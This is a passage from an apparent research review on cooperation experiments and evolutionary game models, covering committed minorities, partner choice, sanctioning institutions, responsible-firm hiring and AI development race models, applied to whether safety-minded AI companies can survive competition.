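It is also puzzling that the rule predicted anything in Rand and colleagues' experiments, since it comes from a model of imitation. They suggest that people may cooperate as long as they do no worse than if everyone defected. In their design, cooperating costs c for each neighbour, or ck in total, so when b/c > k, the benefit b from a single cooperative neighbour exceeds the whole cost. With b = 60, c = 10 and two neighbours, a player spends 20 and gets 60 back from one cooperator. With b = 20, the same c and six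 neighbours, a player spends 60 and needs three cooperators to break even.

This version of the rule is easier to apply to AI companies. A company that warns five rivals about a security flaw may lose less than any one of them gains, so the exchange is worthwhile if just one rival does the same in return. But a company that delays three months for testing may lose far more than it gains from any single rival's delay.

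*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) proposes another explanation that does not depend on imitation. Players in its model look several rounds ahead and temporarily stop dealing with neighbours who exploit them. Cooperation can then take over if b/c exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of neighbours. In the simplest case, where players look indefinitely far ahead and reconsider their strategy every ten rounds on average, a player with one cooperative neighbour out of four keeps cooperating if b/c is above about 2.6. With one out of eight, the threshold is about 4.1. But players in Rand and colleagues' experiments had to treat all their neighbours alike, so this cannot be exactly what happened there.

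Simple learning from experience may be enough to make people cooperate more when their neighbours stay the same. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players learned from the results of their own choices. Those with two fixed neighbours cooperated more than those with changing neighbours when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of the field, adds that results may depend on how many people cooperate at the start and where those people are in the network.

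### Clusters that dissolve when people move

If cooperators can leave defecting neighbours, they might gather on their own. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez tested this in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015) by placing 20 people at random on a grid of 64 cells. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours and whether to move to an empty cell next to them. They could see what their current neighbours had done, but not who would be near them after a move.

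Cooperation fell from about 40% to 20%, roughly as it did in experiments where nobody could move. Small clusters of cooperators formed in most sessions but lasted only a few rounds. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster grew tired of being exploited and either moved away or began to defect.

Movement did little to separate cooperators from defectors. Cooperators moved to escape defectors, but defectors moved to find cooperators, and nothing kept them out of a cluster. As players gathered, the average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about four. The payoffs were equivalent to a b/c of only 3, so conditions would probably have been unfavourable for cooperation even if everyone had stopped moving.

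Free movement therefore does little to protect a cluster of cooperators if anyone can follow them. A careful AI company would face a similar problem if its success attracted applicants who care little about safety and it couldn't screen them. Cooperation has done better in experiments where people could cut ties with particular partners.

### Committed contributors and their neighbours

Clusters of ordinary players often fail because discouraged cooperators stop cooperating. Suri and Watts tested whether committed players, who don't stop, could keep others contributing. In a further 30 sessions, a computer secretly controlled four of the 24 positions. In some sessions all four contributed everything in every round, and in the others they contributed nothing.

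The four positions were spread out so that nearly every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbour. Full contributors in these positions raised the average contribution of the 20 people and non-contributors lowered it, so people were conditional cooperators. But the effect was not consistently larger on highly clustered networks, so neighbours did little to reinforce one another's response.

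Next, Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in two adjacent pairs, so some people had two of them as neighbours while others were two steps away. People next to two full contributors gave more than people next to none, but less than people in the earlier sessions who were next to one. Suri and Watts infer that too much generosity nearby tempts people to take advantage of it.

The effect also did not spread beyond direct neighbours, although James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis had argued in 2010 that cooperation could spread up to three steps through a social network. People two steps from a committed player contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in sessions without committed players.

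Four committed contributors had more influence when they were apart, because they reached more people and had a larger effect on each. This matters for whether to gather safety-minded researchers in one place or spread them out. But the contributors were computer players, which bore no real cost and could not be discouraged. People who always cooperate are also rare. In the 2010 grid experiment, three of the 169 players cooperated in nearly all circumstances during the first part, and nine did in the last.

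### Resilient cooperators

Conditional cooperators are more common, and some of them are surprisingly persistent. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 113 people over 20 weekdays, 94 of whom completed the experiment. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds against randomly chosen anonymous partners, for up to 400 games in total.

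Players knew when each game would end, so they were tempted to defect in the last round. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 50 points each. A player who defects only in round 10 against a cooperative partner earns 52 and leaves the partner with 46. Players who expect a defection in round 10 have a reason to defect in round 9, and in theory the same reasoning should lead them to defect from the first round.

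Cooperation did start to unravel, but the unraveling stopped after about a week. About 60% of the players gradually defected earlier, typically in one of the last few rounds. The other 36 players, almost 40%, kept cooperating until their partner defected. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

The resilient players limited the unravelling because they retaliated. Defecting against one of them in round 8 earns 48, since both players then defect for the last two rounds. Full cooperation earns 50, and defecting only in the last round earns 52. With enough such partners, even a selfish player does well to cooperate for most of the game. The committed contributors in Suri and Watts' experiment never retaliated, so people could exploit them without losing their help.

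Mao and colleagues then simulated what would happen over a longer period. Cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games when 40% of players were resilient cooperators, but unravelled completely when there were none. The simulated tipping point was about 10%, which no experiment has tested with groups of people.

The minority sustained cooperation for everyone, but its members earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. They could keep playing because the experiment didn't remove players with low earnings. A company in the same position might lose investors or staff, even while its rivals benefited from its presence. The minority's members also met other players at random and had no cluster to protect them. Their motives included concern for their partners, fairness and a belief that cooperation would pay in the long run.

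### Zealots in models

Theorists have modelled even more committed players, called zealots, who always cooperate, whatever they earn. Ordinary players can copy either zealots or one another. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda (2012) found that a small number of zealots can make everyone in a large well-mixed population cooperate, as long as payoffs only weakly influence whom players copy.

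Masuda's payoffs are like those on Nowak and May's grid, with 1 for mutual cooperation and T for defecting against a cooperator. The strength of selection, w, runs from 0, where payoffs have no influence on copying, to 1, where they have their full effect. If there are y zealots for every ordinary player, all ordinary players end up cooperating when

T ≤ 1 + y/w

The number of zealots needed for every 100 ordinary players is then:

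| Strength of selection (w) | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |

Zealots have this effect because ordinary players sometimes copy a zealot by chance, but a zealot never copies a defector. When w is small, the steady gain in cooperators outweighs the effect of defectors' higher earnings. The payoffs also help, since a player facing a defector earns as much by cooperating as by defecting. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the same method gives a minimum of about nine zealots per 100 ordinary players when w is 0.1.

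The model's weakness is that it assumes people copy others more or less regardless of payoff. In the grid experiments, players who had defected hardly responded to cooperative neighbours. If a quarter of a well-mixed population always cooperated and the rest followed the formulas for moody conditional cooperation, the rest would settle at about 23% cooperation instead of 21%. If half always cooperated, the figure would rise to only 28%. These formulas come from a single experiment, and people might behave differently if they knew that some players were committed.

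Masuda also does not explain where zealots come from, and notes that evolution in the model would not produce them. They need another reason to ignore their payoffs, or payoffs that differ from everyone else's. A safety-minded company could be in this position if a founder has full control or a donor covers its losses.

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) compares several games under the same rule, by which players are more likely to copy someone the more that person earns. In simulations of the stag hunt with 10,000 players, there was a clear tipping point when zealots, who always cooperate, made up about 15% of the population. Below that share hardly anyone else cooperated, and above it everyone did.

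The Prisoner's Dilemma had no such tipping point in a well-mixed population. Under weaker selection, zealots won over more people, but only gradually. In the snowdrift game, zealots could even reduce cooperation among the rest, because defectors did well by exploiting the zealots. If several AI companies were certain to do a piece of safety research, their rivals might likewise see less reason to do it.

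These results depend on the model. A different copying rule produced a tipping point in all three games, at about 30 zealots per 100 ordinary players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one network with large hubs also produced a tipping point, with cooperation rising once zealots made up more than about 25% of the players. In the stag hunt, the tipping point fell from about 40 zealots per 100 ordinary players to about eight when payoffs had less influence, and disappeared when payoffs had a very strong influence.

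### Why conventions tip and dilemmas usually do not

The best-known experimental figure for the size at which a committed minority can change a group's convention is about 25%. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of people agree on a name for something through repeated interactions in pairs, then added participants who insisted on a different name. When these participants made up about a quarter of the group, they could get everyone else to switch.

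The choice of name was a convention. People gain by matching their partners and have no reason to prefer the old name once others have abandoned it. Suppose a match earns 1 point and a mismatch earns nothing. The table compares switching to a new name with switching from defection to cooperation in a single donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Partners who have already switched | Gain from switching to the new name | Gain from switching to cooperation |
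|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −1 |
| 25% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −1 |

Each person who adopts the new name makes it more attractive to the next. A minority can start this process because people judge by their recent encounters. Some happen to meet several users of the new name in a row and switch, which adds to its numbers. In the donation game, cooperating requires the same sacrifice however many others cooperate, so it doesn't become more attractive as it spreads. The 25% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many safety-minded companies it would take to make their competitors accept a costly delay.

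In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that committed minorities of language-model agents could also overturn a convention in groups playing a naming game. But this game, too, rewarded players for matching each other.

Some safety practices do resemble conventions. If a quarter of AI companies insisted on a common format for reporting incidents, others might adopt it because comparable reports are more useful to everyone who files them. Even companies that care little about safety could then adopt the format, as long as it was no more expensive or difficult to use than another.

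## Does choosing partners and employers help cooperators?

In most experiments with fixed neighbours, a player exploited by one neighbour can respond only by defecting against all of them. A player who can drop the defector can keep cooperating with the rest. Leaving defectors also creates assortment, but cooperators have to know whom to leave and do so before defection spreads to them.

### When ties change faster than behaviour

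*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* models a population in which cooperators may leave defectors before copying them. A thousand actors start with 30 partners each, and half of them cooperate. At each step, an actor either compares its payoff with a partner's and may copy that partner, or reconsiders one of its ties. Everyone prefers cooperative partners, so a tie between two cooperators never breaks. When a cooperator is tied to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The one with the higher total payoff is slightly more likely to decide whether the tie breaks. A cooperator who is 30 points behind still leaves about 46% of the time. A cooperator who leaves then links to one of the defector's other partners at random.

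Whether cooperators survive depends on how often actors reconsider their ties relative to their behaviour. With a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, cooperators die out if ties never change, but eliminate the defectors if ties change more than about four times as often as behaviour. On a fixed network where each actor has 30 partners, the rule b/c > k, where k is the number of partners, would require a ratio above 30. When actors have more partners, ties must change more often for cooperators to win, because there are more bad ties to replace. Researchers can change collaborators fairly easily, but few change employers four times as often as they change their working habits.

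Starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors also hides a difficulty for small minorities. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, solved a related model in which ties change much faster than behaviour. Suppose a tie between a cooperator and a defector is ρ times as likely to break as a tie between two cooperators. For the donation game, their method implies that cooperators gain ground only if their share of the population exceeds

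c / [(b − c)(ρ − 1)]

With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum share is:

| How much more easily mixed ties break (ρ) | Minimum share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 11 | 5% |

Partner choice turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt. A 15% minority would need its ties with defectors to break more than 4.3 times as easily as its ties with other cooperators.

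*Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* (Kun, Boza and Scheuring, 2010) calculates how likely a single cooperator is to take over a population of 100. The chance rose when cooperators could replace defecting partners, and rose most when they looked for new partners among the associates of partners they already trusted. When defectors could also drop other defectors, choosing replacements at random no longer helped cooperators, but the more careful ways of searching still did.

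Cooperators were most likely to take over when actors had about 14 to 18 partners on average. If cooperators have few partners, a single defector can break up their cluster. With many partners, they can absorb the loss of one and have more contacts through whom to find a replacement, but a cluster is harder to form. However, Kun and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating in proportion to the number of partners, so a cooperative act was worth four times as much when actors had 16 partners as when they had four. The result does not show that a team should grow to 16 if the benefit of each act stays the same.

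### Experiments in which people change partners

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested partner choice in online groups of about 20 people. Players started with ties to about a fifth of their group. In each round, they could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. The researchers then picked pairs of players at random, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that member form a tie or cut an existing one.

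When the researchers picked 10% of the pairs after each round, cooperation declined, as it did when neighbours were fixed. When they picked 30%, it remained stable. The b/c ratio was only 2 and players began with about four neighbours, so cooperation survived in conditions where it should fail according to the theory of fixed networks.

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, used the same data to see how players responded to their neighbours. In the fixed networks, defection spread much more strongly than cooperation. Defectors with only cooperative neighbours had about twice the odds of switching to cooperation as defectors with none, while cooperators with only defecting neighbours had about ten times the odds of switching to defection as those with only cooperative ones.

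In the early rounds of the fast-changing networks, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these defectors wanted to attract new partners. Players who had just gained more neighbours paid less attention to what their current neighbours were doing, which supports this explanation. But cooperators surrounded by defectors kept switching to defection, even though they would have done better to cooperate and wait for a chance to leave, perhaps because retaliating at once was more satisfying.

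Players in that experiment could not choose which ties to reconsider. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players in groups of 24 make that choice over 12 rounds. Anyone could end a tie alone, but both players had to agree to a new one. Players could see everyone's last five moves. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1.

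When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed towards the end. A single change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and further opportunities added less and less. The experiment showed no sign of a critical speed of partner changes like the one in the simulations.

Cooperators rarely cut ties with defectors. Only 10% of the changes to ties were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the ties that defectors proposed to them. A new cooperative partner was worth 4 points, while dropping a defector saved only 1, so players used their moves mostly to add partners. Defectors went largely unpunished, and when a few more defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators began to defect too.

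Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. The share of deletions rose to 22%. In seven of the nine sessions that used these payoffs and let players change their ties, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Larger losses from exploitation helped cooperators because they gave them a reason to leave. A careful company that loses little by dealing with a careless one will probably keep doing so, and its business will help the careless company survive.

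These results come from a small pool of 108 experienced players, who each took part in about 21 of the 94 sessions on average. Larger studies broadly agree that changing partners helps, though more change is not always better. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Versus Quantity of Social Ties in Experimental Cooperative Networks*, ran 90 networks with 1,529 people and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of change. People held on to defectors when ties changed too slowly, and defectors formed new ties faster than cooperators could get away when ties changed too quickly. New ties in that experiment did not need mutual consent, which may explain why it found harm from frequent changes and Wang and colleagues did not.

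Players may not even need to know a stranger's history. MindBlog (2018) describes an experiment in which the freedom to change ties produced very high cooperation without information about reputations, though some fixed networks did equally well. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that information can reduce cooperation when players have to pay for it.

It is less clear whether partner choice makes selfish people behave better or mainly brings generous people together. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017), Melamed, Simpson and Harrell classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then placed them in separate or mixed networks. The freedom to change partners increased cooperation only among the prosocial participants. If that holds more widely, a safety-minded group will gain more from choosing its members well than from expecting to reform the others.

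People also choose partners for reasons unrelated to cooperation. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups of about 30 people played 60 rounds, and each player could pay 1 token to give a particular person 2. By the end, players were helping more than 60% of the others, and those who gave to few people received from few. But about 60% of new gifts went to people who were earning less than the giver, and players tended to withdraw help from those who earned more. A cooperator who earns more than others could therefore lose their help.

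### Choosing a group

A person who changes jobs leaves a whole group, and the new group usually has a say in who joins. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) studied this mutual choice in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*. In each session, 16 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Everyone received $10 in experimental money per round, and each dollar put into the common pot returned 40 cents to every member. In some sessions, players saw one another's average contributions every three rounds and could pay a small fee to rank the people they wanted to join. The computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly. In other sessions, players could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from someone in their group.

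| Rules | Average contribution (of $10) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Regrouping | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Punishment | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Both | 8.1 | 13.8 |

Page and colleagues found that regrouping and punishment raised contributions by about the same amount, but punishment alone did not significantly raise efficiency because it used up much of the gain. Regrouping sorted people by generosity, so the first group to form contributed most and each later group somewhat less. Low contributors in the last group had only one another to exploit, and had to contribute more to get into a better group.

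Page and colleagues add that this works when people's opportunities to enter and leave groups are balanced. In 1999, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let people move between groups that could not keep anyone out. Cooperators kept moving away from free riders, who followed them, and average contributions were only 52% of the maximum.

Groups can admit free riders safely if they can change how free riders behave. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this with 84 people in seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Members of either could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In the community with sanctions, a member could then spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one.

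If all 12 people are in the same community, someone who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 17.3 tokens ahead of where he would be if he had contributed them. The other 11 members can remove that advantage by spending six tokens on punishment, which takes 18 from him. Split evenly, that is little more than half a token each.

Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93% did in the last. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table compares the last round of the original with four of the repeats.

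| Experiment | Chose sanctions | Contribution with and without sanctions | Earnings with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 50.1 and 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 45.8 and 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 42.6 and 41.3 |

The result met all the researchers' criteria in five cities. In Warsaw and Oxford, earnings were not significantly higher with sanctions, and Oxford also fell short of the required 75% majority. In every city, the community with sanctions did worse at first. In the original study, its members averaged 36.7 tokens before round 5, compared with 42.6 in the community without sanctions, and overtook the others only later. A strict community therefore needs members who will accept early losses, or someone to cover them.

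Henrich (2006), commenting on the original experiment, noted that people who move to more successful groups can spread cooperation through a population. This requires cooperative groups to be more successful. They were in the experiment because members shared the whole benefit of their contributions, but much of the benefit of AI safety work goes to outsiders. People can also use sanctions against cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) documented widespread punishment of this kind in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In a company where most staff want to ship products quickly, colleagues could similarly punish someone who insists on another safety test.

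### How responsible companies might survive

The economist Robert Frank applied the idea of partner choice to business in a 1996 essay, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* Frank accepted that responsible behaviour raises a company's costs, but argued that the company can make up for those costs because people prefer to deal with companies they trust. Some employees will accept less pay to do work they think is worthwhile, and good candidates may be easier to attract. Customers may pay more or stay longer. Suppliers and business partners can trust the company with work whose quality they cannot check, and owners and managers who trust each other can take on projects that would otherwise invite cheating.

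In *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, also from 1996, Frank asked students at Cornell University about pairs of similar jobs for different employers. Most would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. On average, they said they would need about $24,000 more a year to take the cigarette job. The choices were hypothetical, and few jobs differ so clearly in their effects.

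Kjell Arne Brekke and Karine Nyborg formalized the recruitment argument in 2008. In their model, some workers care about seeing themselves as responsible, and they also shirk less when nobody can observe their effort. A responsible company can attract these workers even if it pays slightly less than its competitors. Workers who care only about money go where pay is higher, so the company screens out shirkers without having to identify them.

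A simplified example shows how motivated workers can cover the cost of responsible behaviour. Suppose an ordinary worker produces 100 and earns 80 at a careless company, which keeps 20. A motivated worker produces 110 and will accept 78 from a responsible company, whose precautions cost 8 per worker. The responsible company keeps 110 − 78 − 8 = 24, more than its rival. If the motivated worker produced only 103, it would keep 17, less than its rival. In Brekke and Nyborg's model, responsible companies can drive out all the others if hidden effort matters enough, even when no customer pays more for their products.

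The argument holds only if managers cannot easily measure effort, which is plausible for AI research. A researcher who looks half-heartedly for dangerous behaviour in a model may produce the same reassuring report as one who looks hard. But sorting harms the rest of the industry, because it leaves careless companies with the staff least likely to look hard.

### Evidence from hiring

Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested the recruitment argument in 2019 by setting up a real data-entry business. They varied the pay they offered and whether they told job seekers about the company's work for good causes. Mentioning this work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. The workers it attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes.

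Other studies suggest that employers seen as socially responsible can pay less. Vanessa Burbano reported in 2016 that workers in an online marketplace asked for up to 44% less after learning that an employer gave to charity. In a 2023 study of Brazilian job seekers, Emanuele Colonnelli and colleagues found that applicants valued signs of environmental and social responsibility at about 10% of the average wage. Highly educated and politically liberal applicants valued them most, and many AI researchers probably fit that description.

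If wages are 40% of a company's total costs, a 10% saving on pay covers precautions that add 4% to those costs. At an AI company that spends heavily on computing, wages might be 15% of costs. The same saving would then cover only 1.5%, and better recruits would have to make up the other 2.5%.

The evidence on better recruits is mixed. List and Fatemeh Momeni found in 2021 that online workers cheated their employer more often when it advertised its charitable giving. They suggest that people who feel they have done some good then allow themselves to behave worse. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues recruited community health workers with posters that stressed either service to the community or career prospects. Those who responded to the career posters visited 29% more households and were no less committed to helping others. An employer that appeals only to idealism can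 miss capable people who care about the mission and also want to advance their careers.

Most of these studies concern short online tasks, charitable donations or public service. None tests whether a company can make up for a costly delay by hiring better researchers. The studies make Frank's mechanism believable, but the size of its effect in the AI industry is unknown.

### When defectors look like cooperators

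All forms of partner choice fail if defectors can pass as cooperators. Suppose a careless company in the example above takes no precautions but spends 1 per worker on looking responsible. If motivated workers believe the company is responsible, it keeps 110 − 78 − 1 = 31 per worker, more than the 24 that a responsible company keeps. Pretending is then the most profitable strategy until recruits find out.

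In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a well-known model of cooperation based on visible marks. Each of 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance. An agent helps anyone whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Agents meet at random and remember nothing, and those with higher scores leave more copies of themselves. When each agent had three chances to help per generation, agents helped about 74% of the time.

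This cooperation kept breaking down and recovering. When most agents had similar tags and high tolerance, a mutant with a similar tag but low tolerance could receive help from all of them while helping few in return. Its descendants spread until a new group with another tag replaced them. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt raised a more basic objection in 2002. Tolerance in the original model could not fall below zero, so agents always had to help others with an identical tag. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse help to everyone, defectors with the same tag as the cooperators appeared and cooperation collapsed.

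Checking partners more closely can help cooperators, but it takes resources. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, Frank considered a game in which two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector earns 6 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. Cooperators can give up 1 to identify one another. Those who do earn 3, while the defectors they avoid are left with 2, so cooperation grows. But once more than 75% of the population cooperates, a cooperator who checks nobody earns more than 3 on average, so cooperators stop checking and defectors can return. The population settles at 75% cooperators, or at 87.5% if checking takes only half as much. If checking takes 2 or more, it isn't worthwhile.

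A signal can reduce the need for checking if it costs an impostor more than an honest actor. The honest actor must be able to afford it, and the impostor must have to pay more than it would gain by being believed. In the hiring example, suppose a signal costs the responsible company 2 per worker and the pretender 15. The responsible company keeps 22, more than the 20 a company earns by being openly careless. The pretender keeps only 16 and would do better to stop pretending. If the signal cost both companies 2, pretending would still be more profitable than being openly careless. An expensive signal is therefore weak evidence by itself, since a rich company can buy an impressive safety conference more easily than a poor but careful one.

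A company's statement that it takes safety seriously is almost useless as evidence for someone choosing an AI employer, because any company can publish one. Letting outside evaluators test models and publish their findings without the company's approval is more informative. This adds little to the costs of a company that already tests carefully, but a careless company must either risk exposure or start testing properly. A costly delay after a failed test is also hard to fake, but it shows only how the company acted under the pressures of that time. Applicants can ask what would happen if the next test failed, who could overrule the safety team, and whether staff could tell outsiders about it.

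## What do models of an AI race say about a safe minority?

In most of the games described so far, a cooperator that meets a defector loses a little and keeps playing. A race is harsher because whoever finishes first may take nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI development as a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. The danger increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

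Teams in that model decide once how careful to be. Later models follow many races and let companies copy successful rivals, so they can show whether a safe minority grows or disappears.

### How the race works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of companies that race in pairs. A company that always develops safely finishes in W rounds and pays a cost c in each. Unsafe development avoids that cost and is s times as fast (s > 1), so a company that always develops unsafely finishes in W/s rounds. In each round, the two rivals divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize, B, which the rivals split if they finish together.

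A company that always develops unsafely has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The risk is proportionally lower for a company that develops unsafely only some of the time. Monitors may also catch an unsafe company, which then earns nothing from the market in that round.

Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit for tat. More companies copy the strategies that earn more per round.

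In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. Han and colleagues' main example has a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4. If the market is left out and each of two safe rivals earns 1, the payoffs are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Company unsafe** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

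Two unsafe companies also split the prize, but they get it s times sooner, unless a disaster destroys it. An unsafe company that races a safe one takes the whole prize.

### Where safety is best but does not spread

Companies earn more if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe development spreads depends on a different comparison. Suppose half of all rivals are safe. A safe company then averages 1/2 and an unsafe one averages 3s(1 − p_r)/2, so the safe company is ahead only if

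p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

In a large population, this condition also determines which of the two behaviours is more likely to replace the other. If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, s is 1.5 and the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78:

| Chance of disaster (p_r) | Better for the companies | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
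| Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

At a risk of 0.6, for example, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A company earns 1.2 by cutting corners against a safe rival, more than the 1 it would earn by being safe. But if everyone cuts corners, each earns only 0.6.

The middle region is wide even if cutting corners speeds up development by only 10%. It then runs from 0.09 to 0.70, because a company that is slightly faster still takes the whole prize.

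Larger races make matters worse, since it becomes more likely that at least one competitor cuts corners and wins. With s = 1.5, Han and colleagues' formula gives these boundaries:

| Companies in each race | Risk above which safe development spreads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The risk above which safety is better for the companies stays at 0.33 in every row.

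In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the company that causes it. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which a safe rival loses some or all of its earnings too, but the boundaries for a short race did not change, because a safe company that has already lost the prize has almost no earnings to lose.

The model also leaves out harm to the public. Including it would make safety the better outcome at lower levels of risk, but safety would spread no more easily, because companies would still copy whatever earned the most. The model therefore probably underestimates the size of the region in which companies race against the common interest.

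### What a small minority would need

These boundaries do not mean that a few safe companies can grow whenever the risk is above 0.78. A safe company gets nothing when it races an unsafe one, so a small minority loses ground at first even when the risk is very high. The payoffs for s = 1.5 imply these minimums:

| Chance of disaster | Share of companies that must be safe, if rivals meet at random | Share of races that must be between safe companies, if they are rare |
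|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No share is enough | 75% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 15% |

In Han and colleagues' simulations, safe and conditionally safe companies dominate in the long run when the risk is 0.9. They can get past the 18% barrier because companies sometimes copy a less successful rival or try a new strategy at random. But this takes many races, and a race to build transformative AI might happen only once.

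Clustering lowers the barrier, as the last column shows, but clustering here means that safe companies race mainly against one another. In the model, sharing research and holding joint workshops does not protect two safe companies if both are competing with a careless company for the same prize.

Conditional cooperation, which needed little clustering in Axelrod's repeated game, does not help in a short race either. A conditionally safe company falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and then matches its speed, so it finishes half a step behind and loses the whole prize. Monitoring also has little effect, because an unsafe company that is caught loses one round of market income but can still win. Neither boundary therefore depends on how often monitors catch unsafe companies.

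If the race instead takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, and market income decides who does well. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, two safe companies earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe companies earn 2 each if they avoid disaster. Conditionally safe companies lose only one round by trusting an unsafe rival, and they have the advantage over unsafe companies once the risk of disaster exceeds 0.25. Companies that are always safe have that advantage only when the risk exceeds 0.64.

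In such a long race, the companies earn more from safety only if the risk exceeds 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, conditional safety can spread even though the companies would earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might need to encourage risk-taking in such cases, though this again ignores any harm to the public. Retaliation can protect a safe minority if many rounds remain, but not if one early lead decides the race.

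### One safe company at the largest hub

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) modelled networks of companies that were either always safe or always unsafe. Each company ran a separate race with each neighbour, and its earnings were the total from those races. Companies then tended to copy neighbours who had earned more.

Square grids made almost no difference, whether companies had four neighbours or eight. In scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs, safe development spread across a much wider range of risks in short races, though unsafe development still won in part of the middle region. The improvement was larger in clustered networks, where a company's neighbours are often linked to one another.

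Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some companies permanently safe, whatever they earned, starting with the largest hubs. In a short race with a risk of 0.5, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs and then levelled off. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

This is the most encouraging result for a safe minority in any of the race models, but it depends on how the model measures success. Suppose a safe hub has 40 neighbours, half of them safe, and one of its unsafe neighbours has four links, two of them to safe companies. With Cimpeanu and colleagues' settings for a short race and a risk of 0.5, they earn:

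| | Total earnings | Average per link |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub with 40 links | 1,056 | 26 |
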